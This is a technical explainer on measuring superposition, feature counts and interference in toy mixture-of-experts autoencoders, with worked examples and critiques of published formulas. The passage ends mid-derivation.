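# Measuring superposition and feature sharing in mixture-of-experts models

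## Features, superposition and sparse experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. A small component called the router scores the experts and selects which ones to run. This design lets engineers add parameters without adding much computation. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) used it in *Switch Transformers* to build language models with up to a trillion parameters. It has since become the dominant way to scale language models, according to Herbst, Wermter and Lee in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

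Researchers who study a network's internal workings want to know which properties of the input each part represents. This is hard in a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every input, partly because a layer can represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks and predicted that mixture-of-experts models would show less of it. Testing the prediction requires measuring how many properties an expert stores, how much they interfere with one another, and how often several experts store the same one.

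### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". The state of a layer with $m$ neurons is a list of $m$ numbers, which is to say a point in an $m$-dimensional space, the layer's hidden space. Models often seem to represent a feature as a direction in that space. When the feature is present the point moves along the direction, and it moves further when the feature is stronger. If feature $i$ has value $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the state of the layer is the sum

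$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i .$$

The best-known evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any, and later work has found that trained models represent some quantities along curves or across several dimensions.

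A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If every feature has its own such direction, projecting the state onto that direction recovers the feature exactly. A model that stores more than $m$ features must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up part of every active feature whose direction overlaps it. High-dimensional spaces reduce the problem, because the number of directions that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $m$. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this alone does not guarantee that anyone can recover the features from their sum. Their survey therefore uses a stricter definition, under which the directions must overlap and a single decoder must still read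 every feature back to a stated accuracy.

Overlapping features cause little error when few of them are active at once. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the model stores them in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to recover $f_1$ from the positive part of $h$ and $f_2$ from the negative part. If at most one feature is active, the decoder recovers both values exactly. If both are active, they cancel and the decoder outputs 0 for each. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. A model that gave the whole dimension to $f_1$ and always output 0 for $f_2$ would have an expected error of $p$, so sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$ the error is 0.02 with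 sharing and 0.1 without it, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

This result depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can undo the cancellation when both features are active, because the hidden state is then the same as when neither is active.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

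A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features. Superposition can cause this, but so can the choice of axes. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. An input that contains only the first feature now sets both neurons to 0.71, and each neuron responds to both features. The neurons are now polysemantic, but the features are not in superposition, because their directions are still at right angles (their dot product is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$) and rotating back recovers both features exactly.

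Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues review work on such networks, in which random initial weights push several features towards the same neuron and the training penalty then keeps them there.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025), the main source on mixture-of-experts models, introduces "monosemantic" in its usual sense, for a feature that lines up with a single neuron. But the paper measures overlap between feature directions, which a rotation does not change, so "more monosemantic" in its results means that a model has less superposition. A clearer name for what it counts is "non-interfering features", which the model stores at substantial strength and with almost no overlap with other features. Herbst and colleagues do apply "monosemantic" to neurons, so the two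 papers can use the same word for different measurements.

### The dense toy autoencoder

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features to check a measurement against. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. Their model is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it.

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each $x_i$ is 0 with probability $S$, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The complement $1 - S$ is the feature density. A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $m$ being smaller than $n$, compresses the input, and the same matrix transposed expands it again:

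$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Using $W$ in both steps removes any doubt about which direction in the hidden layer stands for which feature. The bias $b$ lets the model output an average value for features it does not store, and a negative bias also trims away small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance,

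$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where $I_i$ says how much an error on feature $i$ costs. A common choice is $I_i = 0.7^i$, which gives the tenth feature a weight of about 0.03.

With two features, one hidden dimension, $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias, the input $(0.8, 0)$ gives $h = 0.8$. Expanding $h$ gives $(0.8, -0.8)$, and the ReLU turns this into $(0.8, 0)$, which matches the input exactly. The input $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives $h = 0.2$ and is reconstructed as $(0.2, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.72 if both features have importance 1.

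Elhage and colleagues trained such models with $n = 20$ and $m = 5$. When every feature was active on every input, the model stored the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As they made the features sparser, the model began to store more than five, at first in opposite pairs like the pair above and later in more elaborate arrangements. A version without the final ReLU stored only the top five at every level of sparsity.

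The hidden layer has no activation function, so multiplying $W$ by any rotation matrix $O$ leaves the outputs unchanged, because $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$. The neuron axes are therefore arbitrary, and only the lengths of the columns of $W$ and the angles between them affect the outputs.

### The toy mixture of experts

Chaudhari and colleagues replace the single autoencoder with $E$ of them. Each expert $e$ has its own $m \times n$ matrix $W^e$ and its own bias $b^e$, and would reconstruct the whole input by the dense recipe:

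$$x'^{\,e} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^{\top} W^e x + b^e\big).$$

The router multiplies the input by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The model keeps the $k$ experts with the largest shares, rescales their shares to add up to 1, and uses them as weights $w_e$ in the output $x' = \sum_e w_e\, x'^{\,e}$. It does not run the other experts on that input.

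Suppose a model has four features and three experts, each expert has one hidden dimension, $k = 2$, and all biases are 0. Expert 1 stores features 1 and 2 as an opposite pair, $W^1 = [1, -1, 0, 0]$, and expert 2 does the same for features 3 and 4, $W^2 = [0, 0, 1, -1]$. The router scores expert 1 at twice the sum of features 1 and 2, expert 2 at twice the sum of features 3 and 4, and expert 3 always at 0. The input is $x = (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0)$.

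| Expert | Router score | Softmax share | Weight after top-2 | Hidden value | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.4 | (0, 0, 0.4, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.12 | not selected | none | none |

The output is $0.69 \times (0.8, 0, 0, 0) + 0.31 \times (0, 0, 0.4, 0)$, or about $(0.55, 0, 0.12, 0)$. Both active features come out too small, although each selected expert reconstructed its own feature perfectly. The averaging weights add up to 1, so a feature that only one selected expert stores is scaled down by that expert's weight. The model can correct this by storing the feature in both experts, or by lengthening the feature's weight column (to about 1.2 for feature 1 here). So for $k$ above 1, the architecture itself somewhat favors duplicating features across experts, apart from any effect of the data.

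When $k = 1$, the formulas published by Chaudhari and colleagues give the selected expert a weight of exactly 1 whatever its score, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training the router. Fedus and colleagues also select a single expert, but they multiply its output by the raw softmax share, which depends on the score. If the code of Chaudhari and colleagues follows their formulas, the routers in their $k = 1$ models can learn only from an additional loss term, and without one they stay as initialised.

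The usual additional term is a load-balancing loss, which discourages a router from sending everything to a few favourite experts. In the version of Fedus and colleagues, $f_e$ is the fraction of a batch of inputs that goes to expert $e$, $P_e$ is that expert's average softmax share over the batch, and training adds

$$\alpha\, E \sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e P_e$$

to the main loss. With four experts in even use the sum is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{16}$ and the term equals $\alpha$. If the router sends every input to one expert with full confidence, the term rises to $4\alpha$. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-5}$ and settled on $10^{-2}$. The weight is a compromise, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains: too small and the term has no effect, too large and it pulls the model away from its actual task.

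Chaudhari and colleagues omit the load-balancing term when they count features per dimension, so the loss is just reconstruction error. They report using the term for their maps of how an expert treats a feature as sparsity and importance vary, but this is inconsistent with their list of limitations, which mentions "no auxiliary load-balancing losses". For the maps, they also represent importance by multiplying the last feature's value by a factor $r$ instead of weighting its error, so at $r = 3$ the same proportional error adds nine times as much to the loss as at $r = 1$.

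The toy router receives the true, uncompressed feature values, whereas the simplest router in a language model works from the layer's hidden state, where features may already overlap. The word "expert" suggests a sub-network devoted to one subject, a reading that has been unhelpful in interpretability research. *RouterInterp*, a study of routing, presents evidence that an expert in a language model instead covers a collection of narrow features with no common theme.

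### Sparse features, sparse networks and fair comparisons

Researchers in this field use "sparsity" for two quantities. Feature sparsity $S$ is a property of the data. At $S = 0.9$, an input with 20 possible features has two active ones on average. The active fraction $k/E$ is the share of experts that the architecture runs on each input, so a model that runs one of its four experts has an active fraction of 0.25 however sparse its data are. Chaudhari and colleagues call this ratio "network sparsity", which is confusing because a network gets sparser as the ratio falls.

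The prediction of Elhage and colleagues connects superposition to sparse experts. Most features are absent from most inputs, yet a dense network computes every neuron on every input. Superposition takes advantage of this sparsity by letting rare features share neurons, and a mixture-of-experts model does so by running only some of its neurons on each input. If a network had to compute only its active neurons, it could split a shared neuron into several dedicated ones without extra computation, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. They thought this extreme case was probably too optimistic, since real experts switch on and off in whole blocks.

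Their argument holds computation fixed and lets the number of neurons grow. Holding total size fixed instead tests a sparse model differently. Chaudhari and colleagues match total parameters when they count features per dimension. Their dense model has $n = 100$ and $m = 20$, hence 2,000 weights. They compare it with models of 4 experts with $m = 5$, 10 experts with $m = 2$, and 20 experts with $m = 1$, each of which also comes to 2,000. With $k$ at 1, 2 and 5 respectively, these models use only 5, 4 and 5 hidden dimensions for any one input, against 20 in the dense model. The match also covers only the $W$ matrices. According to the published formulas, every expert has 100 biases and every router has 100 weights per expert, so the 20-expert model has about 6,000 parameters and the dense one 2,100.

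Their maps of sparsity and importance instead compare models with equal active parameters. A dense model with $n = 3$ and $m = 2$ has 6 weights. Its three-expert counterpart with $k = 1$ also uses 6 weights on each input, but it has 18 in total, and its experts together have six hidden dimensions for three features. If the three-expert model shows less overlap than the dense one, the extra hidden dimensions may fully explain the difference. They can't explain a difference in the comparison at equal total parameters, because both models there have 20 hidden dimensions.

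## Counting features from weight norms

In the toy models each expert has one column of weights per feature, and the length of the column shows how strongly the expert stores that feature. This length is the feature norm:

$$\|W^e_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{m} \left(W^e_{ai}\right)^2}.$$

If only feature $i$ is active, with value $x$, and the bias is 0, the expert compresses the input to $xW^e_i$ and then multiplies by the same column again, so it returns $\|W^e_i\|^2 x$. A column of length 1 returns the feature exactly, a column of length 0.9 returns 81% of its value, and columns of length 0.5 and 0.1 return 25% and 1%. At length 0, the expert does not store the feature.

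This scale depends on the toy model using the same matrix to write a feature and to read it back. If the matrices were separate, doubling one and halving the other would leave the output unchanged, so the length of a column in either matrix would mean little by itself.

### Reading a norm chart

Elhage and colleagues display the norms as a bar chart, with one bar per feature and the most important feature first. The height of each bar is the feature's norm, and its colour shows an interference score. The score is 0 if every other feature is at right angles to this one, and it reaches 1 or more if other features can together activate its direction as strongly as the feature itself. A tall bar with a score of 0 means the feature has a direction to itself, a tall bar with a high score means it is in superposition, and a missing bar means the model does not represent it. The chart does not show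 which features overlap with each other, so finding that out requires the full table of dot products, $W^{\top}W$.

For a mixture of experts, Chaudhari and colleagues draw one such panel per expert. Each position along the axis stands for the same feature in every panel. In their introductory example, the data have $n = 20$ features. The dense model has $m = 6$ hidden dimensions, and the mixture has the same total, split across three experts with $m = 2$ each. The dense model represents about 10 features and the mixture about 8.

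That is about 1.7 features per dimension, against 1.3 for the mixture, so the mixture packs its features less tightly. But it still has superposition. Three experts with two dimensions each have room for only six features at right angles, so if the mixture stores eight, at least one expert must hold three or more in its two dimensions.

Such a chart can have more tall bars than features, because one feature can have a tall bar in several panels. If one of eight features has a tall bar in all three panels and the other seven have one each, the chart shows ten tall bars, as many as a dense model with ten features. The number of distinct features is the number of positions with a tall bar in at least one panel.

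The panels also don't show how often the router uses each expert, and an expert that the router never selects is never trained. Its bars still have some height because training starts from random weights. Chaudhari and colleagues use Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, in some of their experiments. It gives each weight a starting variance of $2/(n+m)$. For $n = 20$ and $m = 2$, the average squared column length is about 0.18, so a typical bar has a height of about 0.4 before training. In one of their smallest models, with two features and three experts, the router sends every input to the same expert, leaving the other two unused.

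### The Frobenius count

Reading bars by eye becomes impractical with many features or many models. Elhage and colleagues replace it with a single sum. A stored feature has a squared norm near 1 and a dropped feature has one near 0, so adding up the squared norms gives roughly the number of stored features. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix, which is just the sum of all its squared entries:

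$$\|W\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|W_i\|^2 = \sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ai}^2 .$$

Dividing by $m$ gives the number of features per dimension. If every feature has norm 1, the result is 1 when a model stores exactly $m$ features at right angles and 2 when it stores a pair of opposite features in every dimension.

Elhage and colleagues plot the inverse, $m/\|W\|_F^2$, or dimensions per feature. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the curve plateaued at 1 and at one half as they varied feature sparsity. At one half, the model represented about 60 features in its 30 dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also found that doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features learned when $n$ was much larger than $m$, which justifies dividing by $m$ to compare models of different widths.

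A model cannot store more features than the data contain, so if every column has length 1, the count per dimension can't exceed $n/m$. In the comparison at equal total parameters, with 100 features, this ceiling is 5 for the dense model with $m = 20$, but 20, 50 and 100 for experts with $m$ equal to 5, 2 and 1. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained dense toy models of increasing width on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Every model stored more features than it had dimensions. The ratio of stored features to width peaked around the width at which the model first stored all 10,000. Beyond that point, extra width could only lower the ratio. A falling ratio can therefore mean that the model has run out of features to store.

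### Averaging over experts

Each expert $e$ has a ratio of its own, $R_e = \|W^e\|_F^2/m$. Chaudhari and colleagues combine these ratios into one number for the whole mixture:

$$F = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}.$$

If $p_e$ is the probability that the router selects expert $e$, the formula follows from a simple average. The model runs $k$ experts on each input, and their average ratio is the sum of their $R_e$ divided by $k$. Averaging this over all inputs multiplies each $R_e$ by $p_e$, the share of inputs on which expert $e$ runs. The probabilities add up to $k$ because the router selects $k$ experts for every input, so the factor $1/k$ makes the weights add up to 1.

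Take two experts with $m = 2$. Expert 1 stores four features with norm 1, as two opposite pairs, so $R_1 = 4/2 = 2$. Expert 2 stores two features at right angles, so $R_2 = 1$. With $k = 1$ and a router that sends 75% of inputs to expert 1,

$$F = 0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.75 .$$

If the router sends only 25% of inputs to expert 1, the result is 1.25 with the same expert weights. So $F$ describes the experts as the model uses them on a particular dataset, and changing the router or the data can change $F$ even if the experts stay the same.

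Weighting by use has a clear advantage over a plain average because it gives an expert that never runs a weight of 0. An untrained expert with Xavier weights still has a Frobenius count of about $2n/(n+m)$ features per dimension, which is 1.8 for $n = 20$ and $m = 2$. A plain average would include this count even though the expert has learned nothing.

### Two meanings of the usage weight

Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ in two inconsistent ways. The first is the probability that the model uses expert $e$, as above. The second is the average of the expert's gating weight $w_e$, which multiplies its reconstruction in the output and is 0 on inputs that don't select the expert. The gating weights add up to 1 on every input, so their averages do too. Under the second description, the sum weighted by $p_e$ is therefore already an average, and dividing it by $k$ makes it too small.

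The two descriptions are equivalent when $k = 1$, because the only selected expert always has a gating weight of 1. They differ when both experts from the example run on every input ($k = 2$).

| Reading of $p_e$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Sum | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of selection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average gating weight, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average gating weight, unequal shares | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

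With equal shares, the second reading is half the first. In general, the two differ by a factor of exactly $k$ if every expert has the same ratio $R_e$, or if each expert's average gating weight is its selection probability divided by $k$. Otherwise the factor is only approximately $k$, because average gating weights also depend on how large a share each expert receives when it runs.

The ambiguity affects a comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, whose models with 4, 10 and 20 experts use $k = 1$, 2 and 5, respectively. Suppose every expert in all three models stored exactly $m$ features at right angles, with norm 1. Selection probabilities would give $F = 1$ for each model, but gating weights would give 1, 0.5 and 0.2. With gating weights, superposition would therefore appear to fall as the number of experts grew, even though no expert had any.

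The printed formula is the same under both readings, so settling which quantity the paper computed would require the code behind the published values. A rough check is possible without the code. When nearly all features are active on every input, an expert should store about as many features as it has dimensions, so values near 1 at that end of the curve would suggest selection probabilities, and values near $1/k$ would suggest gating weights. The ambiguity doesn't affect the results for $k = 1$, but the others may be too low by a factor of up to about $k$.

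### What the count misses

The Frobenius count uses the lengths of the columns and ignores the angles between them. A simple case shows how badly this can go wrong. Let a model with $m = 2$ store two features in the same direction:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared norms add up to 2, and dividing by $m$ gives 1, the value expected for a model without superposition. But the two features overlap completely in one hidden dimension, and the second is empty. The model maps both $(0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$ to $(0.8, 0.8)$, so its output doesn't show which feature was active.

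The reason is that $\|W\|_F^2/m$ is the mean of the $m$ squared singular values of $W$. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of $m$ perpendicular directions. Two features at right angles give squared singular values of 1 and 1, while the overlapping pair gives 2 and 0, so the mean is 1 in both cases.

A value above 1 does not prove superposition either, because columns can be longer than 1. When $k$ is above 1, an expert may need columns of length about 1.2 to offset its gating weight, as in the earlier three-expert example. An expert with $m = 2$ and two such columns at right angles scores $2 \times 1.44 / 2 = 1.44$ without any overlap.

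Superposition can also lengthen columns. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features in two dimensions, which it arranged as a regular pentagon. With columns of length 1 and no bias, a feature of value 1 would produce an unwanted output of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, which lie 72 degrees away. A negative bias reduces this output but also lowers the correct one, and the model lengthens its columns to compensate. At a bias of $-0.1$, a squared norm of 1.1 restores the correct output for a feature of value 1, and the five features count as 5.5. Removing the unwanted output entirely would take a bias of about $-0.45$ and a squared norm of about 1.45. The five features would then count as 7.2, and the model would return 0 for any feature weaker than 0.31. Elhage and colleagues report only a slight negative bias, so the actual count was probably closer to 5.5 than to 7.2.

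Short columns cause the opposite problem. A hundred columns of norm 0.1 each contribute 0.01, so together they count as one feature, the same count as for an expert with one perfectly stored feature. Yet the model returns each of the hundred features at 1% of its strength, so for most purposes it has stored none of them.

In a mixture, the formula also counts a feature once for every expert that stores it. Consider two equally used experts with $m = 2$ and $k = 1$. If expert 1 stores features 1 and 2 at right angles and expert 2 stores features 3 and 4 the same way, then $F = 1$ and the model holds four features. If both experts store features 1 and 2, $F$ is still 1, but the model holds only two. So $F$ measures how full the experts are, but not how many different features the model represents.

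### Counting with a threshold

Another way to count is to pick a minimum norm and include every feature above it. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, do this for dense toy models with a cut-off of one half. Their measure is the fraction of features that pass:

$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\left|\{\,i : \|W_i\| > \tfrac12\,\}\right|}{n}.$$

A threshold ignores short columns and counts each long one once, whatever its length. In a mixture, counting the features whose largest norm across the experts exceeds the threshold gives the number of distinct features, even when several experts represent the same one. The drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold. One half is a lenient choice, since a lone column of that length returns only a quarter of the feature's value and leaves 56% of the squared error that dropping the feature would cause.

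The choice of counting rule can determine whether an expert appears to have superposition. Suppose an expert with $m = 2$ has seven columns with norms of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 gives two features, which would fit into two dimensions without overlap. A threshold of 0.5 gives four, and a threshold of 0.25 gives six. The Frobenius count is about 3.0.

Liu and colleagues justify their cut-off by noting that the norms in their trained models cluster near 0 and near 1, so any threshold in the gap gives nearly the same count. But part of this clustering comes from their training method. They control superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks all weights a little at every step. For strong superposition they make the term negative, which pushes every column towards length 1. A norm near 1 in those models partly reflects this push, so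 it is weaker evidence that storing the feature reduced the error.

Under strong superposition almost every norm passes one half, and the distribution splits again around 1. Frequent features tend to lie above 1 and rarer ones slightly below. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second cut-off at 1 to pick out what they call strongly represented features. They find that the fraction above it is about $m^2/2n$, up to a maximum of 1. With $n = 1000$ and $m = 20$, this gives about 200 features, or 10 per dimension, whereas the cut-off at one half would count nearly all 1,000, or about 50 per dimension.

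Guo and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off. They use the participation ratio, which compares the sum of the squared norms with the sum of their fourth powers:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \|W_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \|W_i\|^4}.$$

If $q$ columns share the same length and the rest are 0, then $r = q$, whatever that length is. Raising norms to the fourth power makes short columns contribute little to $r$ when long ones are present. The measure worked well in their models because, at small widths, the norms split into a group near 0 and a group of nearly equal long columns, even though all the features in the data were equally frequent and important. But $r$ depends only on the columns' relative lengths, so when all columns are short it still counts them all.

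| Columns | Frobenius count | Norm above 0.5 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of norm 1, same direction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of norm 1.2, at right angles | 2.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 of norm 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 of norm 1 and 100 of norm 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 2 of norm 0.71, same direction | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The Frobenius count does best in the last row, where a model with one hidden dimension and $W = [0.71, 0.71]$ returns the average of its two features for each of them. The model stores one quantity, and only the Frobenius count gives 1. Solutions like this can appear when every feature is active on every input, because then nothing in the data favors a direction that belongs to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm partly because it does not change when a model stores rotated mixtures of features instead of the features themselves.

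Once a feature's column is long enough to pass the threshold, its length is a poor guide to how well the model stores the feature. In the models that Liu and colleagues trained for strong superposition, the most frequent features had the longest columns. When Guo and colleagues made feature frequencies mildly uneven, the more frequent of the stored features had slightly shorter columns. By their analysis, frequent features get more of the hidden space and have less interference, so they need a smaller negative bias and less extra length to offset that bias. The two studies used different training methods and frequency distributions, so their results do not contradict each other.

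Liu and colleagues also tested how well a threshold count predicts a model's error. If *n* features passed the cut-off, they assumed that the model reconstructs the *n* most frequent features perfectly and returns 0 for the rest. When superposition was weak, the predicted error closely matched the actual error. When it was strong, nearly every feature passed the cut-off, so the predicted error was almost zero. The actual error was higher because it came mainly from overlaps between the columns, which none of these counts measures.

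## Measuring interference between features

Measuring how much features interfere requires the angles between their columns as well as the columns' lengths. Most measures start from the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between columns.

### Reading the Gram matrix

For a single expert with weights $W$, the Gram matrix is

$$G = W^{\top}W, \qquad G_{ij} = W_i \cdot W_j .$$

The matrix $G$ has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries are the squared feature norms. An off-diagonal entry is 0 if the two features are at right angles, positive if the angle between them is below 90 degrees, and negative if it is above. In the toy model, the expert's reconstruction is $\mathrm{ReLU}(Gx + b)$, so each unit of feature $j$ adds $G_{ij}$ to output $i$ before the ReLU.

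Take an expert with $m = 2$ and five features:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.5 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A heat map replaces each number with a colour, for instance red for positive, blue for negative and white for zero. Here the diagonal has three strong red cells, a pale red one for feature 4 and a white one for feature 5, which the expert does not store. The other coloured cells in each row show which features overlap with that row's feature. Row 1 has one such cell, a blue one in column 2, so feature 1 overlaps only with feature 2. An expert without superposition has coloured cells only on the diagonal.

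The two blocks in this map are easy to see because overlapping features are next to each other. Researchers usually order features by importance, which can scatter the same blocks across the map. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on the remaining axis. Shuffling the features hides this grouping in $G$ but does not change the $m \times m$ matrix $M = WW^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue of $M$ is the total squared length of the columns of $W$ along the corresponding eigenvector. The triangle's three unit columns are spread evenly over two dimensions, which gives two eigenvalues of 1.5, and the pair's two unit columns lie along one dimension, which gives an eigenvalue of 2.

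Chaudhari and colleagues give a slightly different formula for each cell in their heat map's caption, $\hat W_i \cdot W_j$, where $\hat W_i$ is column $i$ rescaled to length 1. Rows for features with norm 1 stay the same. In the example above, however, row 4 would contain $-1$ and 0.5 instead of $-0.5$ and 0.25, so a half-length feature would look more strongly stored than it is.

Individual off-diagonal entries of $G$ can also be accidents of training. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two dense toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions from different random seeds. The entries that helped reduce the loss were clearly positive in both models, but the interference entries in one model were unrelated to those in the other. A claim that two particular features interfere therefore needs evidence from more than one training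 run.

### The interference score

The interference score adds up one feature's overlaps with all the others:

$$Q_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\hat W_i \cdot W_j\right)^2 .$$

In the five-feature example, features 1 and 2 each score 1. Features 3 and 4 overlap only with each other, but feature 3 scores 0.25 and feature 4 scores 1. Their scores differ because a feature's score uses the full length of the other feature's column but only the direction of its own, so a strong feature interferes with a weak one more than the weak one interferes with it.

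The sum must exclude $j = i$, as in the original definition by Elhage and colleagues. In Chaudhari and colleagues' paper, the caption to the norm charts gives a sum over all $j$, but the caption to the maps of sparsity and importance excludes the feature itself. Including the $j = i$ term adds $\|W_i\|^2$ to the score. A fully stored feature with a direction to itself then scores 1 instead of 0, and each member of an opposite pair scores 2 instead of 1. A score of 1 could therefore mean no interference or a great deal of it, depending on the formula, and the captions do not show which formula the code used.

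Some interference is unavoidable once an expert stores more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for columns of length 1, which implies that $q$ stored features in $m$ dimensions have an average score of at least $q/m - 1$. Ten features in six dimensions therefore average at least 2/3, however well training arranges them. A difference in score between two experts can come from how many features they store as well as from how well they arrange them.

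### Feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues combine norm and interference into the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \left(\hat W_i \cdot W_j\right)^2} = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\|W_i\|^2 + Q_i}.$$

Here the sum does include $j = i$. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For an opposite pair in one dimension, $W = [1, -1]$, each feature has a squared norm of 1 and an interference score of 1, so each feature's dimensionality is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$.

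In a regular pentagon with columns of length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. The overlaps are 0.31 and $-0.81$, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The interference score is $2 \times 0.095 + 2 \times 0.655 = 1.5$, so the dimensionality is $1/2.5 = 2/5$.

Two features on the axes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, do not overlap, so each has a dimensionality of 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic but leaves each feature's dimensionality at 1. The measure therefore detects superposition but not polysemantic neurons.

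| Arrangement (columns of length 1) | $m$ | Interference score | Dimensionality of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Regular pentagon | 2 | 1.5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Two features on the axes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same two, rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two features 60 degrees apart | 2 | 0.25 | 4/5 | 1.6 |
| Two features in the same direction | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

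The last row is the case where the Frobenius count wrongly indicated no superposition. The total of 1 in this row shows that one of the two dimensions is empty.

Elhage and colleagues found that dimensionalities in trained dense models cluster at particular fractions. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, these include 2/3 for triangles in two dimensions, 3/4 for tetrahedra in three, and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which arrange eight features in three dimensions. Averaging over all features would hide this structure.

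Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity "capacity" and interpret it statistically. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $D_i$ is the squared correlation between feature $i$ and the reading $W_i \cdot h$ along its own direction. For the opposite pair this is 1/2, and no linear readout can explain more of the feature's variance. This calculation leaves out the ReLU, so a feature with $D_i = 1/2$ may still be almost perfectly recoverable.

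### The limit on total dimensionality

The dimensionalities of all features in an expert add up to at most $m$. The proof by Ivanov and colleagues compares each one with a leverage score, a quantity from regression. Suppose first that the columns of $W$ span all $m$ dimensions, so that $M = WW^{\top}$ has an inverse. The leverage score is

$$\ell_i = W_i^{\top} M^{-1} W_i .$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of $D_i$ by $\|W_i\|^2$ gives

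$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2} = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{W_i^{\top} M W_i}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $(a \cdot b)^2 \le \|a\|^2\|b\|^2$ for any two vectors. Choosing $a = M^{1/2}W_i$ and $b = M^{-1/2}W_i$ makes $a \cdot b$ equal to $\|W_i\|^2$, so

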